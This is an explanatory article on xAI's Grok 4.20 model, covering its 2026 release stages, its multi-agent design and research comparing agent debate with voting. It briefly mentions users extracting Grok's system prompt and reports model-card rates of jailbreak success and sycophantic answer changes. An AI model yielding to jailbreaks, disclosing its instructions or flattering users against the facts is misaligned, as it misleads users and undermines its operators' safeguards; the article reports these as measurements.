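# Grok 4.20: xAI's February 2026 Public Beta, Its Multi-Agent Design and Its Test Results

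## What xAI released and when

Grok 4.20 is a large language model from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI opened it to the public as a beta, or trial version, on 17 February 2026. The model, also called Grok 4.2, came after Grok 4.1 and before Grok 4.3. It is one of the models behind the Grok chatbot, which people use on grok.com, in apps for iPhone and Android, and inside X (formerly Twitter), the social network that xAI owned when the beta opened. Software developers can also connect their own programs to the model and pay for what they use.

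xAI and Musk made three claims for the release. Several agents, meaning copies of the model that work on one question as a team, would give a better answer than a single copy. The model would improve every week. And it would be more truthful, and less "woke", than its rivals. On its developer page, xAI's *Grok 4.20*, the company still advertises "the lowest hallucination rate on the market", a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact.

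### A few terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It answers a question by making that prediction repeatedly, each time adding a small piece of text called a token. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word may take several. Developers pay by the token, at a higher rate for the tokens the model generates than for those they send it.

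A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A company can keep training a model after saving a checkpoint, so two checkpoints with the same product name may answer the same question differently, and a test score strictly applies only to the checkpoint the tester used. xAI labels its checkpoints with what look like dates. Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, is labelled 0709. The developer version of Grok 4.20 is labelled 0309, which would be 9 March, the day before developers got it.

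A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. The company that runs a chatbot can use one to set the chatbot's tone, how it handles sensitive subjects or which tools it can use. The company can edit the system prompt without changing the checkpoint, so the chatbot's behavior can change quickly without new training.

xAI offers Grok 4.20 in a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. The reasoning version first writes out intermediate steps, working through the problem much as a student does on scratch paper, and then gives its answer. That takes more time and more tokens. The non-reasoning version answers at once. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*, a catalog of the Grok versions that Google resells, recommends the reasoning version for understanding documents and for long tasks that involve many calls to outside tools, and the non-reasoning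 one for jobs where speed matters, such as customer support.

### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

The first Grok went into beta in November 2023. xAI released Grok 4, the start of the line that led to Grok 4.20, on 9 July 2025 and presented it as the top scorer on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Alongside it came a "heavy" version, in which multiple agents collaborated on difficult problems, at $300 a month, as reported in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Grok 4.20 extended the multi-agent approach to much cheaper subscriptions, which now included a team of four agents.

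Grok 4.1 followed on 17 November 2025, and two days later xAI gave developers a faster variant, Grok 4.1 Fast. Before the end of the year, Musk said Grok 4.20 was three to four weeks away, which would have put it in January at the latest, but it had not been released by the end of that month. In mid-February, Musk said the new version would arrive that week and would be a significant improvement on 4.1 (Abdul, 2026, *Elon Musk announces launch of Grok 4.20 this week*, 16 February). He had not yet disclosed what would change. xAI released Grok 4.20 that week, as he had said.

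xAI had bought X in March 2025, a purchase that Contrary Research describes as part of a strategy to tie Musk's companies together, with X supplying an audience and a continuous stream of data. At the start of February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI. Condon and O'Brien (2026) covered the merger in *'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'* on 3 February, two weeks before the beta. The deal brought Grok and X into the same company as SpaceX's rockets and its Starlink satellite internet service, as Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* noted. SpaceX paid entirely in stock, and the combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion, according to *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. xAI accounted for $250 billion of that, if *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, from a much smaller news site, is correct.

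Some co-founders also left in February, the month of the merger and the beta, and by May 2026 all 11 of the original co-founders had gone, according to *太空人做“硅基人”* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a report by the news agency Cailian Press carried on a Chinese investors' feed. The report suggests that the loss of staff may be an important reason why xAI fell behind its competitors in those months, which is a reasonable guess by the journalist.

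The company has since changed its name twice, which makes its documents confusing to read. Musk disclosed the name SpaceXAI in May, and the company formally adopted it about five months after the purchase (ProPakistani, *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*). On 4 October Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). By the end of that month the company was using the new name commercially, in a "SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network" for firms that build on Grok (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). Google Cloud and parts of the company's own documentation still use xAI, the name under which Grok 4.20 came out.

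### The release in stages

xAI released Grok 4.20 in stages over about two months and was preparing the next model before the last stage was complete.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 February | Musk announces the public beta of Grok 4.20 |
| 18 February | Musk announces the beta of Grok 4.20 Heavy |
| 3 March | xAI releases Beta 2 |
| 10 March | Developers get Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-agent |
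| 19 March | xAI promotes the four-agent mode to paying subscribers worldwide |
| 7 April | xAI publishes the model card |
| 14 April | Google Cloud puts Grok 4.20 on general release |
| 17 April | Beta of Grok 4.3 begins |
| 30 April | Grok 4.3 reaches developers |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 |

Musk made the first announcement on X. It was already 18 February in Asia, and some sites there give that date for the launch. The beta was opt-in, so users stayed on their previous model unless they picked Grok 4.20 from the list. The Heavy version, which uses 16 agents on a question instead of the standard four, entered public beta the next day. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Heavy Is Here*, from the blog of a shop for Tesla owners, reports this and reproduces Musk's dated post, which is the better evidence. Beta 2 came two weeks later with a short list of fixes,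 given in LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released*.

On 10 March, SpaceXSI announced in its *Release Notes* for developers that both Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-agent were live. However, in a 12 March post quoted in Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026), Musk still described the Heavy version as "Beta 2" and promised a third beta.

A week later, on 19 March, the official Grok account advertised that four agents would analyze a question and debate each other, and said this was "available now to SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers globally". LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* (2026) reported the post as the launch of Grok 4.20, although the beta had opened a month earlier. Much of the disagreement over dates among secondary sites probably arose because events in February, early March and mid-March could each fairly be called the release.

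SuperGrok is xAI's subscription, and Premium+ is the top paid tier of X. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, from March, lists SuperGrok at $30 a month and SuperGrok Heavy, the tier with the 16-agent version, at $300. Axios reported the same $300 price for the heavy version of Grok 4 the previous summer. The shop's blog also lists free use of Grok 4.20 on grok.com, within limits, while xAI's post of 19 March mentions only subscribers. Both could be true if free users got a few queries, or got the model without the team of agents, but it is safer to assume that the four-agent mode was a paid feature.

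xAI published the model card, its report on its own safety tests, on 7 April. By then the public had been using the beta for seven weeks, and developers had been building on the model for four.

The end of Grok 4.20's beta is harder to date. The 10 March entry in the release notes does not use the word "beta", and no later entry announces general availability, the usual term for a product that a company considers finished and will support. The clearest date comes from a reseller. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the model as generally available from 14 April 2026 and describes it as xAI's flagship, a position it held only briefly.

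### The models that replaced it

The beta of Grok 4.3 began three days later, on 17 April. Developers got the model on 30 April and general availability followed on 6 May, according to Apidog, a developer-tools vendor. The release notes don't mention Grok 4.3, so these dates rest on Apidog's blog. They fit xAI's official notice, *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, under which Grok 4.3 had to be ready to replace older models by mid-May. Grok 4.3 was the first Grok to accept video as input.

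The dates from 8 July onward come from the company's own pages. Grok 4.5 came out that day, the first release since SpaceX went public and acquired Cursor, a startup whose AI coding tool is popular with programmers. Axios' *Scoop* reports that xAI trained the model with Cursor and pitched it more for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot. Users in the European Union had to wait until 17 July. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes it as a development of Grok 4.5 with a longer supplementary training run and a focus on long-running agents. Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, has a new and larger base model, and its training leaned toward problems that take many hours, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

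At the end of June, Musk promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. One came out in each of July, August and September, although Grok 4.6 sounds more like an extension of its predecessor than a model trained from scratch. A new voice model came out in October, but no new text model did, and Grok 4.7 was still the latest in the release notes when SpaceXSI updated them on 2 November.

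Developers can still use Grok 4.20. On 15 May xAI retired eight older models, including Grok 3, the original Grok 4 and both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, and redirected most requests for them to Grok 4.3. Grok 4.20 was not one of them. xAI still sells the March checkpoint on its developer page, and Google Cloud offers the reasoning and non-reasoning versions alongside Grok 4.3, 4.6 and 4.7. The multi-agent version also appears to be available, since *xAI models*, an independent tracker whose newest entry is Grok 4.6, lists all three developer versions of Grok 4.20 as active.

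## How the four-agent system answers a query

Grok 4.20 can answer a query in single-agent mode, where one copy of the model works alone, or in multi-agent mode, where several copies start on the question at once and share what they find. In multi-agent mode, one copy, the leader agent, writes the answer, and the others are called sub-agents. The main official account of this process is *Multi Agent*, an xAI developer page last updated on 24 November 2026. xAI still labels the feature a beta there, and Grok 4.20 remains the only model that supports it, despite newer releases.

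The page gives few details about how the system works. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from copies of Grok's system prompt that users extracted from the chatbot. xAI has not published that prompt, so its details are less certain than the official outline.

### From question to answer

In its advice to developers, xAI gives the example of a query to compare the top three electric-vehicle makers by battery technology, range, charging infrastructure and projected sales. When xAI's server receives such a query, it starts the agents, and they all begin work on it. Each agent can use tools, which are programs outside the model. xAI provides tools for searching the web, searching posts on X, running code and searching documents the developer has uploaded. The developer chooses which tools to switch on.

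To use a tool, an agent writes a request, such as a search phrase, in a fixed format. The server runs the search and adds the results to the text the agent is working from. The agent continues from there, often with another search. For the car query, one agent might look up battery ranges while another finds past sales and runs code to project them forward. xAI says agents specialize in tasks such as searching the web, analyzing data and synthesizing findings, but does not explain how they come to divide the work. If the developer doesn't switch on any tools, the agents have only what the model learned in training.

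The agents also share their findings. xAI says only that they "discuss and collaborate", but the extracted prompts show one way they can do this. elifuzz (2026), an online collection of Grok's system prompts, has a copy dated 17 February, the day the beta opened. That copy includes a tool, chatroom_send, that lets an agent write to one teammate, several or all of them. If a teammate is reasoning, the message goes directly into the text the teammate is working from. If the teammate is using another tool, the message arrives with that tool's result. An agent can also pause to wait for a message, for ten seconds by default and two minutes at most, with a total limit of 200 seconds for all pauses.

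The "debate" that xAI advertises therefore works much like a group chat. An agent that receives an objection has extra text to consider and may or may not change its answer. Its teammates apparently see only the messages it sends them, since nothing in the prompt gives them access to the rest of its reasoning.

Finally, the leader writes the answer "on behalf of the entire team". The leader has the same tools as the sub-agents, so it can search and calculate as well as collect their reports. If the user asks a follow-up question, the agents can build on the earlier exchange.

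The extracted prompt may not be genuine, because a chatbot can make up text when asked for its instructions. However, a second copy, on a documentation page titled *Grok 4.2*, has the same opening lines, the same two communication tools and the same time limits, and a model is unlikely to invent a 200-second limit twice. But the two copies may have a common origin, and the second page wrongly dates the model to 2025. An official text would settle the matter. xAI has published earlier Grok prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, but in September 2026 the SpaceXAI page there showed no update to that collection since 18 November 2025, three months before the beta.

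### What the user sees

A developer who sends a query gets back the leader's answer and a record of the leader's tool calls. xAI encrypts everything from the sub-agents, including their reasoning, searches and conclusions, and leaves it out of the response by default. Developers can request the encrypted material to keep the team's full context for a follow-up question, but they can't read it.

This makes mistakes hard to trace. If the answer to the car query contains a wrong sales figure, the developer can't find out which sub-agent supplied it, or whether the leader overruled an objection from another.

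The token count gives some idea of how much work the user doesn't see. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company that offers the model to its customers, includes a sample request for the three laws of thermodynamics on its page *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*. The question is about ten tokens long, but the request used 11,014 input tokens at a setting that should mean four agents. Nearly all the rest presumably comes from instructions, tool descriptions and messages between the agents, with much of that text counted once for each agent. xAI also bills developers for this hidden work.

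People who use the Grok apps may see more of the agents' work. *Grok 4.20: 4-Agent System Explained*, published by Verdent, which sells its own multi-agent coding tool, describes a live display of notes and progress from each agent. Verdent cites no source for this, and the notes could be summaries of the agents' reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

### Four agents or sixteen

Developers can choose a team of four or 16 agents. xAI recommends four for "quick research and focused queries" and 16 for deep research on complex subjects. Its example for four agents is a narrow question about the difference between TCP and UDP, two common methods of sending data over the internet. Its example for 16 is a comparison of the programming languages Rust, Go and Haskell on memory safety, handling of simultaneous tasks, programmer productivity and the maturity of the software around each language.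 This comparison splits easily into parts that could be divided among more agents.

xAI's own software kit has a setting for the number of agents. In the other programming interfaces, the developer has to use the one for "reasoning effort", where low and medium both mean four agents, and high and xhigh both mean 16. This is a little confusing. Reasoning effort usually controls how much a single model reasons before it answers, so a developer who moved from medium to high in the hope of slightly more thought would get four times as many agents.

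In the apps, only the Heavy plan includes the team of 16. According to xAI, the larger team does more thorough research but takes longer and uses significantly more tokens. The company does not give figures for the extra time or tokens, or explain what the 12 additional agents do.

### One model in two modes

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model card from April, gives two clues to how the team of agents was built. It states that Grok 4.20 "can be deployed in two modes", single-agent and multi-agent, and it outlines one course of training for both. The model first learned from public data, third-party data and data that xAI generated. xAI then trained it further on particular kinds of knowledge and skill, and finally on example answers and with rewards for good responses. The card mentions no separate training for a researcher or critic agent.

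The other clue is xAI's reason for not reporting multi-agent results on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The test has to replace the system prompt, which xAI says would "interfere with each subagent's instructions". The sub-agents therefore work from written instructions of some kind.

Together, these suggest that the agents are copies of one model and that xAI probably sets any fixed roles in their instructions. Custom agents, a related feature announced on 8 March, work that way. Users can set up as many as four agents by writing instructions for them, according to Basenor.

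The agents may differ even less than that. According to the extracted prompt, the other agents "are given the same prompt and tools as" the leader. Taken literally, this means that the agents differ only in name and in which one leads. The model card's wording is consistent with this, since each sub-agent could have its own copy of identical instructions.

Even if the agents were identical copies of one model, their work would differ, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random. Two copies can start differently, search for different things and reach different conclusions. The agents could also message each other to divide up a question, which would be enough to produce the specialization that xAI describes to developers.

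xAI has not disclosed which of these is right. It has also not disclosed whether it trained the agents to work as a team, or how the leader chooses between conflicting findings. Some developer blogs state that each agent has a small trained add-on that gives it a distinct persona, but neither the model card nor the developer documentation mentions one.

### Harper, Benjamin and Lucas

In most accounts of Grok 4.20, an agent called Grok coordinates the other three and writes the answer, Harper does research, Benjamin handles mathematics and code, and Lucas challenges the others. In Tech Jack Solutions' *Grok's Multi-Agent Architecture* (2026), a typical account, Lucas is a designated skeptic who looks for flaws in the other agents' conclusions.

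The names are probably genuine. The opening sentence of the *Grok 4.2* copy of the prompt lists Harper, Benjamin and Lucas as Grok's collaborators. The copy at elifuzz has a placeholder in place of the names. Neither copy gives any of them a speciality.

No known xAI document, published prompt or staff post assigns these roles to the agents. The developer documentation and the model card don't mention the agents' names. The official Grok account's post of 19 March, which LatestLY reproduced, came closest, but it mentioned only "four independent agents". Tech Jack Solutions and Verdent both repeat the roles in detail but acknowledge that xAI has not confirmed them.

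The secondary accounts also disagree. Intelligibberish's *xAI's Grok 4.20 Uses Four AI Agents That Argue With Each Other* (2026), published on an AI news site three days after the beta opened, describes Lucas as the agent for creative thinking. OKX's *Grok 4.20 How It Works*, a social media post in a cryptocurrency exchange's feed, lists all 16 agents of the Heavy version by name and gives Harper, Benjamin and Lucas quite different roles.

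| Source | Harper | Benjamin | Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibberish | Research and facts | Logic and math | Creative thinking |
| Basenor | Research | Logic and math | Contrarian analysis |
| Tech Jack Solutions | Research | Logic and code | Finding flaws |
| OKX | Creative writing | Data, finance and economics | Coding |

In the OKX list, an agent called Charlotte handles mathematics. LushBinary, a software agency, describes yet another team, made up of an Analyst, a Creator, a Critic and a Synthesizer. Some of these lists may have come from people asking Grok about itself, since a chatbot will produce a plausible job description for any name. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same names appear with different jobs.

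The role of Lucas matters most because an agent designed to always dissent would challenge every answer, even when the other agents agreed. If Lucas is another copy with the same instructions, an answer is challenged only when the agents happen to reach different conclusions. The available evidence slightly favors the second possibility, but it depends heavily on one sentence in an unofficial copy of the prompt.

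### The four phases

The same secondary accounts usually describe four phases: the leader splits the query into parts, the agents work on them in parallel, they debate the results, and the leader combines what remains. Intelligibberish's *Grok 4.20 Turns AI Into a Debate Team* (2026) and Tech Jack Solutions both give this sequence. Tech Jack Solutions adds that every query goes through it and that the team drops any claim its members cannot jointly support.

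xAI confirms the rough outline: agents work at the same time, they discuss, and the leader writes the answer. But it does not document an opening step in which the leader hands out parts of the question, or a rule for dropping claims. The extracted prompt has no phases at all. Messages can arrive while an agent is still reasoning, so the agents are free to start arguing well before any of them has finished. xAI could have trained them to follow a routine that the prompt leaves out, but it has not said so.

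Tech Jack Solutions is also a weak source on this point. In an article marked as verified in June 2026, it said developers could not yet use the multi-agent version, although xAI had released it to them in March.

### How much longer it takes

In its February article, Intelligibberish also attributed to xAI the claim that four agents take only 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as one. Less than three weeks later, it gave the same range for the amount of computing, which is a different quantity. Four people working side by side for an hour finish in an hour but put in four hours of work. Neither version of the figure appears on xAI's developer page or in its model card.

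The range of 1.5 to 2.5 times a single agent is plausible as a measure of delay, because the agents run at the same time. The user waits for the slowest agent whose reply the leader needs, plus the time for messages and the final answer. The range is harder to believe as a measure of computing. The usual explanation is that the agents share one set of parameters. This saves memory, and the server may be able to process their shared text only once, but each agent still has to generate its own tokens. Four agents that each did as much as a single agent would need close to four times the computing, so each would have to do considerably less to bring the total within the range.

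The March article also reports a wait of 13 to 14 seconds before the first token of an answer, but this figure can't confirm the ratio without a single agent's time on the same question.

### Grok 4 Heavy and other multi-agent systems

xAI had sold a multi-agent model before. When it launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, xAI described the method as "parallel test-time compute", meaning extra computing at the moment of answering, as opposed to during training. This let Grok "consider multiple hypotheses at once". Musk explained that several agents worked independently on a problem and then "essentially compare notes and then yield an answer", as quoted in Built In's *Elon Musk’s xAI Debuts Grok 4, Claims Major Performance Gains*.

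The agents did not simply vote, according to The Batch's *Grok Raises Questions, Meta Poaches Talent, California Reframes AI Regulations*. Voting, the easiest way to combine several answers, fails when only one agent has found the right solution. If the agents compare their work, the agent with the right solution has a chance to persuade the others.

Grok 4.20 uses the same basic idea, with some additions. Its documentation describes a designated leader and a choice of team size, and the extracted prompt describes messages sent partway through the work. xAI did not disclose the architecture of Grok 4 Heavy, which may already have had some of these features, so the lower price was the only change users could be sure of.

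Other companies' multi-agent tools give developers more control. Verdent noted in spring 2026 that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a main agent can pass parts of a task to sub-agents while the developer decides how the work is organized. xAI coordinates Grok 4.20's agents on its own servers, so developers don't have to build the coordination themselves, but they can't inspect or change it.

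## Whether several agents give better answers

xAI sold multi-agent mode on the claim that a team of agents answers better than one. Its model card compares the two modes on a few safety measures but gives no accuracy scores, and independent testers don't seem to have filled the gap. The best evidence therefore comes from research on other models, where the result depends heavily on the task and on how much computing the single agent gets.

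### Why a team might do better, or worse

The simplest case is a majority vote. Suppose three agents each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, because any of the three could be the one that is wrong). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents, the figure is 83.7%.

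If the agents all get the same questions wrong, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. If they behave like a single agent on half the questions and independently on the rest, the vote is right 74.2% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. For example, if three independent agents are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

Grok 4.20's agents appear to be copies of one model, so they probably share many of their errors. Chance differences in how they reason and what they search for will cancel some mistakes. But if the model learned a wrong date in training, all four copies are likely to give it.

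Agents can also improve their answers without voting. They can divide a long task so that each covers its part more thoroughly. One agent can check another's work, which is especially useful when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with code that an agent can run.

These gains depend on communication, which can go wrong. An agent with the right answer may give it up because its teammates disagree, or leave a crucial detail out of a message. Grok 4.20's leader writes the final answer, so even when most of the team is right, the result can be wrong if the leader chooses a wrong member's answer.

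### What xAI measured

xAI reports results for both modes on six tests. Lower is better on all of them.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20, single-agent | Grok 4.20, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Answer changes after a misleading hint | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Contrastive sycophancy | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests answered | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
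| Same, with a user jailbreak | – | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Same, with a system jailbreak | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A jailbreak is wording designed to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Both modes had access to xAI's internal tools, so the tools gave the team of agents no advantage. The card does not give the number of agents.

The biggest difference is in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For each question on Humanity's Last Exam, xAI asked the model for an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. It sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence (0% to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on) and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The root-mean-square calibration error combines these gaps:

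error = √( Σ (nᵢ / N) × (aᵢ − cᵢ)² )

N is the total number of answers, and nᵢ is the number in bin i. Within that bin, aᵢ is the share of correct answers and cᵢ is the average confidence. Σ denotes the sum over all ten bins. xAI mentions weighting but doesn't give the weights. The formula here weights each bin by its number of answers, which is the usual method.

For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 answers with 50% confidence. It gets 60% of the first group right and 40% of the second. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, so the error is √(0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.1²), or about 0.24. Squaring the gaps makes large ones count for more.

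In multi-agent mode, Grok 4.20's confidence was typically off by about 26 percentage points, against 19 for a single agent. Both are far better than Grok 4's 58. The team was probably more overconfident than the single agent. The formula doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but xAI presents this as a test of overconfidence, which is much more likely on such a hard exam. One possible reason for the difference is that the leader takes agreement among the other agents as confirmation, although copies of one model can easily make the same mistake.

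xAI had to mark the answers from both modes as right or wrong to calculate these figures, so it must know how accurate each mode was on the exam. The card doesn't include those scores.

Two of the other tests measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of its own judgment. In one, which Anthropic developed, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In xAI's example, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and says it might be nitrogen, when the correct answer is hydrogen. The score is the share of answers that change when the user includes the misleading hint.

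The contrastive test is xAI's own. It turns a real conversation, such as one about UFO sightings, into two versions, one in which the user believes in aliens and one in which the user doesn't. The score is the share of pairs in which the model's two responses differ substantially. Multi-agent mode did slightly better than single-agent mode on the Anthropic test and slightly worse on this one.

These differences are too small to mean much. xAI gives no margins of error and doesn't say how many questions it used for either sycophancy test. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily produce both gaps, and the contrastive test would need about 2,000 pairs of conversations before a gap of 0.03 was unlikely to be luck. Rounding may also exaggerate the jailbreak gap, since true rates of 0.0149 and 0.0151 would appear in the table as 0.01 and 0.02. The calibration gap is harder to dismiss, but it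 is only one result from one exam.

### Evidence from outside xAI

The closest thing to an outside comparison comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) ranks Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning seventh for text and has a second entry under the same name, ranked 11th for text and seventh for search. AIgazine, a minor news site, attributes the second entry's ranks to the multi-agent version, which would explain the duplicate. *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), a summary of Arena's data by the bank MUFG, shows that by 8 April the single-agent version was still seventh for text and the multi-agent version was ninth.

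So voters did not prefer the team's answers, and may have slightly preferred the single agent's. But people vote for the answer they like, which is not always the accurate one. Models a few places apart in the ranking can also have nearly identical scores.

*LiveMACE* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade in markets, ran Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode but had to exclude the results. Some responses contained huge batches of repeated tool calls, including one with 1,363 requests for essentially the same function. The researchers capped the number of calls and removed duplicates, but the problem came back. This is little evidence of how good the multi-agent mode's answers are, but it would worry a developer who wanted to leave the system running unattended.

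### Debate against a simple vote

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate, an influential method for teams of language models. Each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and then revises its own. After a few rounds, the system picks a final answer, often by majority vote.

Either the debate or the vote could be responsible for any improvement, so Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated their effects in *Debate or Vote*. They gave teams of five agents seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In one condition, the agents voted on their initial answers without debate. In another, a central agent combined the others' answers after each round, which is roughly what Grok 4.20's leader does at the end. The table shows average accuracy for two small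 models, with two rounds of debate.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, all agents see all answers | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did best, although it took less computing than the debate. Extra rounds of debate didn't help. After five rounds, Qwen's average in the open debate had fallen to 70.5%.

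The central agent did worse than a single agent. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% by vote and 43% through the central agent, so the agents usually had the right answer but the central agent often failed to give it. A stronger model may be better at judging the other agents' work. With a larger version of Qwen, the central agent scored 80% on school math problems, above a single agent (75.7%) but well below the vote (94.3%).

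Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why debate adds so little. They treat an agent's belief as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. The share of each color is the probability that the agent gives that answer, and the agent adds a matching ball for every answer it reads. Suppose each agent's urn has seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. If an agent reads five answers, an average of 3.5 will be right, so its urn will then hold an average of 10.5 right balls out of 15, which is still 70%. The right answer's share rises in some debates and falls in others, but its average stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

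The argument assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them. If good reasoning persuades agents more often than bad reasoning, debate should help. The researchers estimated how much it could help by preventing agents from changing a correct answer. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%, well above the result from voting. The method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers in advance, but it suggests that debates lose a lot of accuracy when agents abandon correct answers. xAI may have trained Grok 4.20's agents to keep correct answers, and these experiments with standard models would not show the effect of that training.

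In one of the few cases where debate beat voting, the agents had assigned roles. A team that included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting. The difference is small, but it gives some support to the idea of giving agents different roles, as secondary sites say Grok 4.20 does with Harper, Benjamin and Lucas.

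The clearest evidence that agents talk each other into mistakes comes from *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026). Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered independently. Calibration error, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy without squaring, rose from 0.079 to 0.271. xAI's model card shows a gap in the same direction, although Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than Grok 4.20.

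In another task in the paper, the team had to choose among four candidates. Each agent received all four criteria that favored a wrong candidate but only two of the six that favored the right one, so the agents had to pool their evidence. They scored 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. An agent that had picked the same wrong candidate as its four teammates switched only 4.4% of the time, but it switched 63% of the time when the researcher replaced the teammates' messages with irrelevant ones.

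### One agent with the same amount of computing

A team of agents can use far more tokens than a single agent, so any advantage it has may come from the extra computation. A single agent that worked for longer might do just as well.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required combining several facts. One kind of team had two solvers, a fact extractor, and a skeptic, roles much like those usually attributed to Grok 4.20's agents.

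With 1,000 thinking tokens, one agent averaged 41.8% across four models, against 38.8% for debate and 38.1% for the team with roles. With 10,000, one agent was only slightly ahead of the team with roles, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

Teams compared better with single agents when they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone. But telling the single agent to analyze the question more carefully raised its score to 45.5%. The limits were also less exact for Gemini, whose teams produced more visible reasoning than the single agent under the same nominal limit.

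Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. An agent writes its messages from material it has already read, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than that material does. If Y is the answer, C the full material and M the messages, then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I is the amount of information one variable gives about another. An ideal single agent that reads everything will therefore do at least as well as one that relies on its teammates' summaries.

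Real models lose track of details in long or confusing material. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a team that worked in steps outperformed the single agent. The study also didn't allow tools, whereas Grok 4.20's agents can search the web. Together they may read more than one agent could handle well, which seems the best reason to expect a benefit on large research questions.

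Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed nine studies, including the two above, to see how much the choice of baseline matters. Teams had beaten a single quick answer from one model in 123 cases, but the lead disappeared in 53 of them when the model could generate several answers and combine them, for example by voting. Across all comparisons with this stronger baseline or with a single agent on a matched budget, teams tied or trailed 74% of the time and scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so these figures probably understate how well teams do in general. In the paper's own test on the multiple-choice questions, debate scored 56.7% and a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1%, a difference well within chance. The vote used about 14,000 tokens, while the debate used nearly 20,000.

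### The kind of task matters most

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on longer tasks that require tools, which are closer to the kind of work xAI recommends multi-agent mode for. It compared a single agent with four team designs, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how the best and worst designs' average scores differed from the single agent's. The changes are relative, so a rise from 40% to 60% would count as +50%.

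| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| System administration and similar tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis splits naturally into parts. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator can combine the results. The design most like Grok 4.20's, in which a coordinator leads and the other agents can also message each other, raised the average score from 34.9% to 60.4%.

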